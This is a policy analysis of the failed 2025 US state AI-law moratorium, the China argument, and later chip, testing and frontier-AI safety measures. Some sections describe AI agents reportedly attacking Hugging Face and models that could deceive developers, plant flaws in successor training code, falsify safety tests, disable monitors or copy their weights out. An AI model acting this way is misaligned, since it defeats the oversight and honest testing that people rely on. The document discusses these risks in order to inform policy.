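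To win Blackburn over, Cruz agreed with her on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted general laws on subjects such as children's safety online and the use of a person's name, image or voice. But a state could enforce such a law only if the law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Without Blackburn, the Democrats and the other three Republicans would have had 50 votes to remove the provision, and an amendment fails on a tie. The deal could have saved the provision, although Susan Collins of Maine, who later co-sponsored the amendment to remove it, might have cast the 51st vote. Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) reported that Republicans seemed closer to keeping a modified pause.

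Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after agreeing to it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She told the Senate that the language had problems. Cantwell had said that the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had warned that the wording about burdens could lead to many lawsuits.

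According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz withdrew the compromise, said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead. Some time after four in the morning, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it.

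### What supporters said about China

Cruz named China most often and most bluntly. Other supporters spoke about a race or adversaries and left listeners to infer that they meant China.

| Supporter | Argument | Named China? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, three days before the vote | Removing the moratorium would be a "massive gift to communist China" | Yes |
| Cruz, on the Senate floor | China "hated the deal" | Yes |
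| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Light federal rules would "help rather than hobble the U.S. in winning the AI race" | No |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | The moratorium was essential to "stay ahead of our adversaries" | No |
| Tillis, after the vote | China does not regulate AI "on a province level" | Yes |

Cruz made the first remark to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The statements by Sacks and Lutnick come from Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Sacks clearly had China in mind. In a talk covered by CIO Dive the same month, he said it was a "misguided view or fallacy" to think America was far enough ahead of China to do as it pleased.

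In a more ordinary version of the argument, the main problem was the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* reprinted statements from eleven supporters. Only one, the American Innovators Network, mentioned China. Five others referred to American leadership or competitiveness, and five of the eleven complained about a "patchwork" of laws. Most of these groups seem to have used China to make a familiar business complaint sound more urgent.

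A patchwork of state laws can be annoying and expensive without determining which country leads in AI, and none of these statements included an estimate of how much state laws would slow American companies. The laws that senators discussed made the connection to competition with China harder to see. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and a senator could reasonably doubt that repealing it would help the United States build better frontier models. Cruz said his text already exempted the ELVIS Act, but Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, disagreed.

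### Did Republican opponents answer?

The main Republican opponents' objections appear in the Congressional Record, The Dispatch and AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Two of the responses to the China argument come from the Daily Caller News Foundation and a letter by 17 Republican governors (2025).

| Opponent | Main objection | Response to China in the same remarks |
|---|---|---|
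| Blackburn | States protect children and artists, and Congress has failed to | None |
| Hawley | AI could destroy many jobs | None |
| Greene | States' rights, and nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years | None |
| Mike Davis, conservative activist | An "AI amnesty" for large technology companies | None |
| Skrmetti | Broad definitions endanger Tennessee's laws | The risk is real, but the text is still unacceptable |
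| 17 Republican governors | States already protect children and consumers | Competition does not justify sacrificing Americans' safety |
| Daniel Cochrane, Heritage Foundation | States must be able to protect their citizens | Conservatives all want to beat China but disagree about how |

Some opponents answered the China argument, but Blackburn, the senator who led the revolt, did not. She didn't mention China in her floor speech or in her article a week later, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), which credited the result to concern for "children, creators, and conservatives". She didn't need to refute Cruz, because a senator could accept everything he said about Beijing and still vote against a provision they thought would expose children to sexual deepfakes.

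The governors gave the most careful answer to the China argument before the vote. They accepted that "AI dominance" was part of the competition with China and pointed out that states had banned companies with Chinese ties from owning farmland and property near military bases. But they argued that the country should not sacrifice people's "health, safety, and prosperity" to win. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, made the same case in a newspaper article, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*. Her record on Chinese land ownership made it hard to call her soft on China.

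This reply mostly weighs one goal against another and barely disputes that state laws would slow American companies, although the governors did say that their laws encouraged AI's growth while curbing its abuses. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, addressed the claim more directly when he told AP that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules. Other conservatives mentioned the China argument but turned to other concerns. Tutor (2025), in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, noted that supporters wanted to preserve the lead over China, then wrote that they were ignoring the "more immediate and dangerous" threat to children.

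A fuller rebuttal came more than five months after the vote. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, argued for the Heritage Foundation that rules can help the United States win:

1. The winner of the race will be the country whose people use AI most, whoever invents it first.
2. China can order people to use AI, but the United States has to persuade them.
3. Americans will use AI more if they trust it.
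4. They will trust it more if there are laws governing it.

Dorsey cites surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, and in which 81% of respondents said that laws would make them more willing to trust AI. The first finding partly weakens the second step, because people who like AI products hardly need orders to use them. What people say would increase their trust may also differ from what makes them use a product. The rebuttal works best for commercial competition, because a hawk who fears Chinese military AI cares more about what the best systems can do than about how many Americans use a chatbot at work.

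One Democrat, Cantwell, used China against Republicans, calling Cruz's text a "massive giveaway to China" in *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's minority. But the remark followed a complaint about a different part of the text, which would have auctioned radio frequencies that military drones use. It was a national-security argument against the bill, not a reply to Cruz on state AI laws.

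### Why the argument was not enough

Adam Thierer of the conservative-leaning R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans made the difference. Many conservatives believed that social media companies had suppressed their views during the pandemic and around elections. Accepting the China argument meant freeing the same industry from state laws for a decade and trusting that the country would benefit. Cruz seems to have recognised the problem, because he combined the China argument with a warning that Democratic states would force AI companies to adopt "woke" ideas.

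The lack of federal rules made that trust harder to win. Senators who disliked a patchwork of state laws could support a national standard, but the moratorium came with only the possibility that Congress would write one later. Blackburn cited Congress's record on online privacy and deepfakes to argue that it probably wouldn't.

Republicans may also have felt little pressure from Trump. Cruz had predicted that few of them would be "eager to defy President Trump", and he told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "terrific". But Davis said he had texted Trump urging him to stay neutral. After the vote, the White House told AP that the president fully supported the bill without the moratorium. The result therefore doesn't show how Republican senators would respond if Trump made the China argument himself and publicly demanded their votes, as he did on other subjects.

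The next roll call that night suggests that mentioning China rarely changes a vote on its own. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked the Senate to protect tax credits for solar and wind projects so that the country could "compete with China". Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, replied that the subsidies would benefit adversarial nations, and her amendment failed 47 to 53. Senators in both parties can cite China to support policies they already favor, and colleagues who oppose those policies can usually find a reason to ignore the argument or use it against the policy.

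### What 99 to 1 measures

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of a ten-year moratorium. That is true of the provision, but the 99 votes to remove it greatly overstate opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own text, so at least one of the 99 wanted it. After he withdrew the compromise, a senator who voted to keep the provision would have been defending the harsher ten-year version against Republican governors and parents of children harmed online, with no chance of winning.

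*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media, who welcomed the result but noted that only hours earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to survive. His remark describes the Senate's mood better than the final tally does. If all 47 Democrats had voted against the ten-year version, the four leading Republican opponents and Collins would have brought the total to 52. Rick Scott of Florida, who told Bloomberg that states should be free to innovate, might have made it 53. These numbers are rough, since other Republicans may have had private doubts, but they suggest a close contest.

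Several senators who voted to remove the moratorium also favoured a national law. Blackburn wrote that states should be free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" such as her own bill on children's online safety. Cantwell wanted a federal framework too. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told The Dispatch that "everybody wins" with a single policy agreed in advance. Their votes show that the China argument was not enough to win support for preemption without federal protections, though it might be enough for a bill that included them.

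On Saturday, Cruz said that any Republican who voted to strip the moratorium would be surrendering the AI race to China, but on Tuesday he voted to strip it himself. He may have been accepting defeat. Still, if the other 52 Republicans had believed that the vote would decide the race, more of them would probably have joined Tillis in voting to keep the moratorium.

### The defence bill and the executive order

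Supporters of preemption soon tried again. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, Cruz included it in a legislative framework he released in September 2025. In November, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption in the annual defence bill, and Trump complained the next day that state overregulation threatened the country's economic success. Defence bills almost always pass, and one about military strength should have suited an argument about China very well.

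The attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed. Dorsey cites a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed the idea and 19% supported it. In November the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter to congressional leaders opposing both this plan and a possible executive order. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) reports that objections, including some from Republican state leaders, also delayed the order for a few weeks after a draft leaked.

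Trump signed the order in December. He could do that without persuading a majority of senators, so the order adds no new evidence about the argument's appeal in Congress. Sacks defended the policy with the familiar argument that "a confusing patchwork of regulation" would not win the AI race, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media group. The order could not settle the matter alone, and it directed Sacks and the White House science office to propose a national framework to Congress.

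The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes the industry's version of preemption, soon gave an example of the trouble this would cause among Republicans. Although Sacks had said the government needed to stop Democratic states such as Colorado from imposing "woke ideology", the institute said the first major target of the White House's campaign was a Utah bill with two Republican sponsors.

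The patchwork itself was also disputed. In January 2026 Sacks worried that "1,200 different AI laws" could lose the country the race, Fortune (2026) reported. The Institute for Family Studies examined 276 enacted state laws and found that only 33 (12%), passed by twelve states, contained rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI. This count answers the charge that every state is going its own way, but it doesn't measure the burden of the laws. One demanding law in California could affect every large AI company more than 100 laws about how state agencies use chatbots would.

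### Would voters punish a Republican for preemption?

In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies published a survey of almost 6,200 Americans that included two relevant tests. The sample combined a national survey with larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah.

The first test presented five quotations about AI without naming their sources. In one, Sacks called for doing everything possible to help American companies "win", removing red tape and building the most AI infrastructure. Among voters overall, 35% agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither. More voters therefore agreed with Sacks than disagreed, although Michael Toscano and Lyman Stone, who wrote the study, conclude that Americans are sceptical of his outlook. His statement was just less popular than one from Hawley, who said that AI works "against the working man" (44% agreed), and one from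 Pope Leo XIV about moral discernment (60%).

The Sacks quotation is also a weak test of the China argument because the printed text mentions winning but doesn't name China or any other rival. Respondents could agree because of China, because they dislike red tape, or because they want a data centre job in their town. And the test measured whether they agreed with the quotation, not whether it changed their views on state laws.

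The second test was a randomized experiment. Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one hypothetical candidate for Congress, who was either a Democrat or a Republican and held one of three positions:

- AI companies should be liable for harms to children.
- The law should limit state regulation of AI.
- The government should speed up permits for power plants that serve AI data centres.

Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters were more likely to vote for candidates who supported liability for harms to children. The pattern for preemption was more unusual. Toscano and Stone grouped the states by how well Trump did there in 2024, into 17 red states, 17 purple states, and 16 blue states plus Washington, DC.

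In red states, both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters strongly opposed Republican candidates who supported preemption. In purple and blue states, those candidates generally did not lose support, and Republican-leaning voters in blue states even favoured them. Nationally, Republicans were fairly neutral, while Democrats opposed candidates who supported preemption, with little variation between states.

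One plausible reason is that preemption would override different laws in Republican and Democratic states. Republicans in Arkansas or Utah would lose rules that their own party's legislators wrote, while a Republican in California might welcome protection from Democratic ones. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, made this appeal in 2025 when he said the moratorium would stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China. The difference between states would also explain why so many Republican governors objected. If this explanation is right, a voter's reaction depends more on which party runs their state than on how much they fear China.

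Michigan doesn't fit this explanation well. The study counts it as purple, but its Republican-leaning voters were among the most willing to turn against a candidate who backed preemption. The groups were also fairly small. About 1,030 people judged each of the six combinations of candidate party and position. If half leaned Republican and a third of those lived in each type of state, each group would have about 170 people, and the margin of error would be 7.5 points on a percentage and nearly 11 on the gap between two types of state. The real groups were uneven because five of the six larger state samples came from red states.

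Toscano and Stone advise skepticism about people's claims that they would switch votes. They also write that no pro-AI position benefits politicians, which is hard to reconcile with their finding about Republicans in blue states. Most importantly for the China argument, respondents learned what the candidate supported but not why, so we don't know whether a candidate who said that state laws help China would have escaped the penalty in red states.

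### A super PAC with two messages

Congress and the industry kept looking for a version of preemption that could pass. The Institute for Family Studies reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a nine-part proposal soon after Trump's order, while Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, discussed a federal framework with the White House. Senator Blackburn, who had defeated the moratorium, released her own bill, and its official title includes the goal of eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". She thus adopted part of the moratorium supporters' complaint, but paired it with rules for AI companies.

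Republicans and Trump's voters remained divided over how much regulation to accept. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described a conflict in May between wealthy technology supporters and much of the president's base. In June, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the administration's attempt to override state laws "bad policy" and "even worse politics" (Institute for Family Studies, *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape*, 2026).

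The industry also took its case to elections through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that its backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and that it planned to spend more than $100 million on the 2026 midterms. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) quotes its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, promising a national framework that "wins the race against China" and protects children. After the 2025 vote, a message about China alone may have seemed too risky.

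The super PAC's best-known target was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which makes large AI companies report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. The group's leaders told TechCrunch that laws like this would "open the door for China" to win the race for AI leadership (TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*).

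The super PAC's affiliate used a different argument in an advertisement for voters. According to City & State, it attacked Bores for his work at the software company Palantir, claiming that he had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for deportations. The affiliate presumably thought that Democrats in Manhattan cared more about immigration enforcement than about China. This was probably a sensible guess, since only 14% of Democrats call China an enemy. But the campaign was a poor test of the China argument, because at least some of the money went into other messages.

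Bores lost the primary in June 2026, but this was not a clear victory for opponents of AI rules. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also notes that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC Leading the Future attacked him, so the attacks may have made him better known. Newsday reports that the super PAC still opposed him after accepting a modified RAISE Act, which became law.

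Spending doesn't easily explain the industry's modest results. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups that called themselves pro-innovation had spent $22 million on the 2026 elections and pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million. After 35 elections, Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return.

The November 2026 midterms can't settle how voters judged the China argument, because a national result can't separate their views on AI and China from their views on prices, immigration or Trump. Even before the midterms, an ordinary preemption bill needed Democratic votes, because Republicans held only 53 Senate seats in 2025 and bills outside budget reconciliation usually need 60 votes. But in the Institute for Family Studies' experiment, Democratic-leaning voters opposed candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws.

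## Which safety measures has the security argument carried into policy?

When the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, it left state AI laws in force but created no federal safety rules. Since then, concern about foreign threats has helped produce a voluntary government review of new models, a requirement that the Pentagon write security standards for its AI suppliers, and chip controls that the Trump administration has both loosened and tightened. No federal law requires companies to check whether a frontier model would deceive its developers or escape their control. The security measures may have *crowded out* such a law by taking attention, money or votes it would have received, but the effect may be small because most of them are voluntary, unfinished or stuck in Congress.

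### Who backed what, and what became of it

Some federal measures only help American companies compete. Others, such as testing and incident reports, can guard against both foreign enemies and an AI system that escapes control. A few mainly address misalignment.

| Purpose | Measure | Main backers | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Faster permits for data centres | Trump | Ordered in July 2025 |
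| Competition | Larger tax credit for chip factories | Republicans in Congress | Law since July 2025 |
| Security, control indirectly | Export controls on chips | Biden, Trump, many in both parties | In force, with repeated changes |
| Security, control indirectly | Chip Security Act | Cotton (R), Foster (D) | Candidate for the annual defence bill |
| Competition and security | GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Passed by the Senate in 2025, then dropped |
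| Security and control | Government review of new models | Trump | In place, voluntary |
| Security and control | Permanent federal testing centre | Obernolte (R), all of the House Science Committee | Through committee |
| Security and control | Incident reports and audits (FRONTIER Act) | Obernolte and Franklin (R), Trahan (D) | In committee |
| Security and control | Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Both parties | Law, no budget of its own |
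| Misalignment | Compulsory tests for loss of control | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No vote as of September |
| Misalignment | Research into how models work | Trump's AI Action Plan | Recommended |
| Misalignment | Limits on AI that builds its successors | No leading sponsor | No federal law |

The measures that serve only competition met the least resistance. On the day Trump published his AI Action Plan, he ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres. The budget law that the Senate passed after removing the moratorium raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25% to 35%. Democrats had led on subsidies in 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which offered about $39 billion in grants for chip manufacturing and also won Republican votes.

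The China argument may not deserve the credit for this success, because these measures also gave companies money or freedom, whereas a testing law would require companies to give something up. Nothing suggests that the grants for factories took money away from testing, although they come to 3,900 times the $10 million that Congress allowed for the federal AI testing centre in fiscal 2026.

### Chips

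Chip controls help keep AI under control only indirectly, if American companies use their lead for safety or if governments one day need to know where the chips are to enforce a joint limit.

Trump's chip export policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It then withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world and controlled exports of some model weights. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December it allowed sales of the stronger H200. In November 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it tightened the rules again. A president can make these changes without Congress, so some China hawks want the limits written into law.

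The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final act after opposition from the White House and Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in those sales. Concern about China and support from both parties were not enough to overcome that opposition.

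The Chip Security Act is about smuggling. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), exporters could verify where their chips are through inspections, written assurances from companies or location signals. Location signals would be the toughest option. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Nothing travels faster than light, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most

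300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away.

A slow answer doesn't prove where a chip is, since networks are often slow. The signal also doesn't show what the chip is computing, so inspectors would need much more than location data to enforce a limit on dangerous training.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

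The bill has also become easier to satisfy. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, examines the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets the department choose which kind. One option is "periodic" audits. A smuggler could prepare for these by returning the chips before an audit, and Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise.

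In December 2026 Banks was still urging the Senate to pass chip controls in that year's defence bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that he cited a new Reagan Institute survey in which 57% supported strict limits on selling the most advanced chips to China. So even the measures closest to the China argument, which Republican voters like most, had gone more than a year and a half without a final vote.

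### From safety to security at the testing centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he still gave the centre a national-security mission. Its job was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for back doors and other hidden dangers in foreign AI. CAISI later ran the tests of DeepSeek's R1 that Anthropic cited.

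The new mission favours tests of *capability*, meaning what a model can do when asked. Misalignment is mostly about *propensity*, or what a model tends to do without being asked. OpenAI's agents needed both to attack Hugging Face. A capability test might show that a model can break into a hospital's network, which is useful to know whether the danger is a foreign hacker or a runaway system, but it won't show whether the model would do so to finish an unrelated task.

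The security mission has probably helped the centre to survive. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to give it a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An institute with "safety" in its name and a reputation as a Biden project seems unlikely to have won the same vote.

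The bill authorizes $20 million a year for the centre, twice the 2026 level. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favoured a higher figure.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with five frontier companies, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy. They are separate from the review that Trump ordered in June 2026, in which other agencies have the leading role.

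### The order Trump signed

Trump cancelled a May 21 ceremony to sign an earlier draft of the order because he disliked the text. PBS quotes him saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a new model, while some in the industry had asked for 14. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30. Trump thus cited the race with China as his reason for rejecting the longer version of a measure meant to protect the country from foreign attackers.

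The signed text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works in four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
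4. The government and the developer choose the partners, who use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, and it does not mention loss of control, deception or alignment. It also directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to break into computers. That suits a case against a criminal gang better than one in which the agents chose their own targets, as happened the following month.

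Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national-security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The administration finished the detailed framework by August 3 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the review, companies would store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs.

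Officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to their public versions. This makes sense if the danger is a hacker who gets the finished product. It helps less with misalignment, because companies use their models internally first. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, starts using it in February to write code for the next model, and plans to give it to partners in June. The government's 30 days would begin in May, after the model had spent three months helping to build its successor.

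*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the framework may be stronger than it looks because companies are free to refuse in name only. An episode in June suggests what kind of pressure the government can apply. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Officials used a trade policy tool to respond to a safety flaw. They could do the same with a model that deceived its developer, but a licence controls who may receive a model, not how it behaves.

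The government has used security powers more broadly in the past. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on their most powerful models and the results of their safety tests. His order's definition of such models included those that could evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Security framing as such therefore can't explain the missing words in the 2026 order, since Biden used a security law to cover the same danger.

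### One measure, two dangers

Weight security shows how much the two aims overlap. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. The company keeps them on isolated servers, requires two people to approve any copying, and lets no more than 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) leave the servers each second. A spy who got in would need

10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds

to send the weights out. That is about 116 days, long enough for someone to notice. The limit would be just as much of an obstacle to a misaligned model trying to copy itself to a computer outside the company. Up to this point, anyone worried about loss of control should want the same protection as someone worried about China.

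But a model can do harm without its weights leaving the company. Employees use their company's models internally, often to write software, and a misaligned model could plant a flaw in the code that trains its successor, falsify a safety test or switch off a monitoring program. A harmful change to a program might take up two kilobytes, which the limit would let through in a fiftieth of a second, and the security log would record it as authorized use of the model by an authorized employee.

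To catch this, the company needs other measures, such as testing whether the model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, having a separate system check its work, and requiring human approval before the model changes training code. This problem doesn't involve a spy, so an official concerned only with whether China could steal the model has no reason to ask for these measures.

Secrecy can even make safety research harder. Outside researchers find it harder to look for deception in a model when fewer people are allowed to use it, and they can't check a classified benchmark or an unpublished framework. A government could solve this by giving independent testers security clearances, as it does for other secret work, but that would need political support.

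### Measures aimed at losing control

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the most direct test for misalignment in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to release advanced models without taking part. Companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for loss of control and for scheming, in which a system hides its abilities or aims from the people running it. It would also assess how adversaries could turn a model into a weapon, so the bill uses the security argument without depending on it. A year later the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote.

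The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats theft and misalignment together. Companies would have to prepare for and respond to any "critical safety incident", a term that covers:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people
- loss of control of the model
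- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Large developers would publish a safety framework, follow it and hire independent auditors every year. The framework would have to explain how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, which would close part of the gap in Trump's review. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, which would make a security official responsible for dealing with models that deceive their makers.

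Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with cosponsors including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He promised that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the country "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). He had made a similar appeal to leadership for the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that he and Trahan released in June (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). That draft combined safety rules with a three-year preemption of many state laws, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

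The Hugging Face attack gave the FRONTIER Act's supporters a vivid example, though they had almost certainly written its clauses on loss of control before OpenAI disclosed the attack that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). That month the bill was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a non-security bill that week, on how data centres affect electricity costs.

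Congress has passed one law that mentions the most advanced AI, the defence act for fiscal 2026. It requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, including safeguards that keep appropriate decisions with humans, and to study what adversaries are doing. The deadline for creating the committee passed in April, but *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by the end of June that it existed. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months.

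The same act requires the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity standards for companies that supply it with AI, covering insider threats and tampering with training data. Congress asked the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of these standards against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already written in a January memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Legislators who pass safety rules through the defence bill still depend on the Pentagon to carry them out.

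Research has been less controversial. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the plan called for a national research strategy focused on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The plan justified this partly on military grounds, since commanders can't rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. The security argument is most useful for alignment here, because generals and safety researchers both need to know why a model does what it does. The plan did not say how much the government should spend.

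Tests for misalignment also lag for a technical reason. Evaluators can give a model a practice network and see whether it breaks in. They have no equally clear test for deception, since a model that recognizes the test can behave well until the test ends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed federal framework and says that metrics for loss of control and for AI improving itself do not yet exist. An official who wanted to regulate both cyberattacks and misalignment could therefore start with cyberattacks simply because those tests were ready.

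### What three states did without the China argument

California, New York and Illinois, all with Democratic governors, have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

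California's law deals with misalignment directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Companies must explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will evade their oversight, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These duties cover the months that Trump's review leaves out. Although the state set out to prevent accidents, the law also requires companies to protect their model weights, which defends against spies.

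When California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, he said it would protect communities while letting the AI industry thrive. New York Governor Kathy Hochul presented the RAISE Act as a common standard with California at a time when Washington was doing too little. Neither governor made China the main reason for acting. Opponents brought up China, as in the campaign against Alex Bores, but this did not stop the laws.

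The FRONTIER Act's clause about a model that deceives its developer matches the one in SB 53 almost word for word. The most specific federal language on misalignment therefore seems to come from a state law that its supporters defended as a public safety measure, not from the work on espionage or chips. The federal bill is also stricter about loss of control. California counts it as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the federal bill drops that condition. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count in California only if it met another part of the definition, such as the one on deception.

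These laws show that a legislature can pass rules on loss of control before it has passed any on foreign theft. Advocates may still need the security argument in Congress, because Democrats control all three state governments, while a federal bill usually needs votes from both parties in the Senate.

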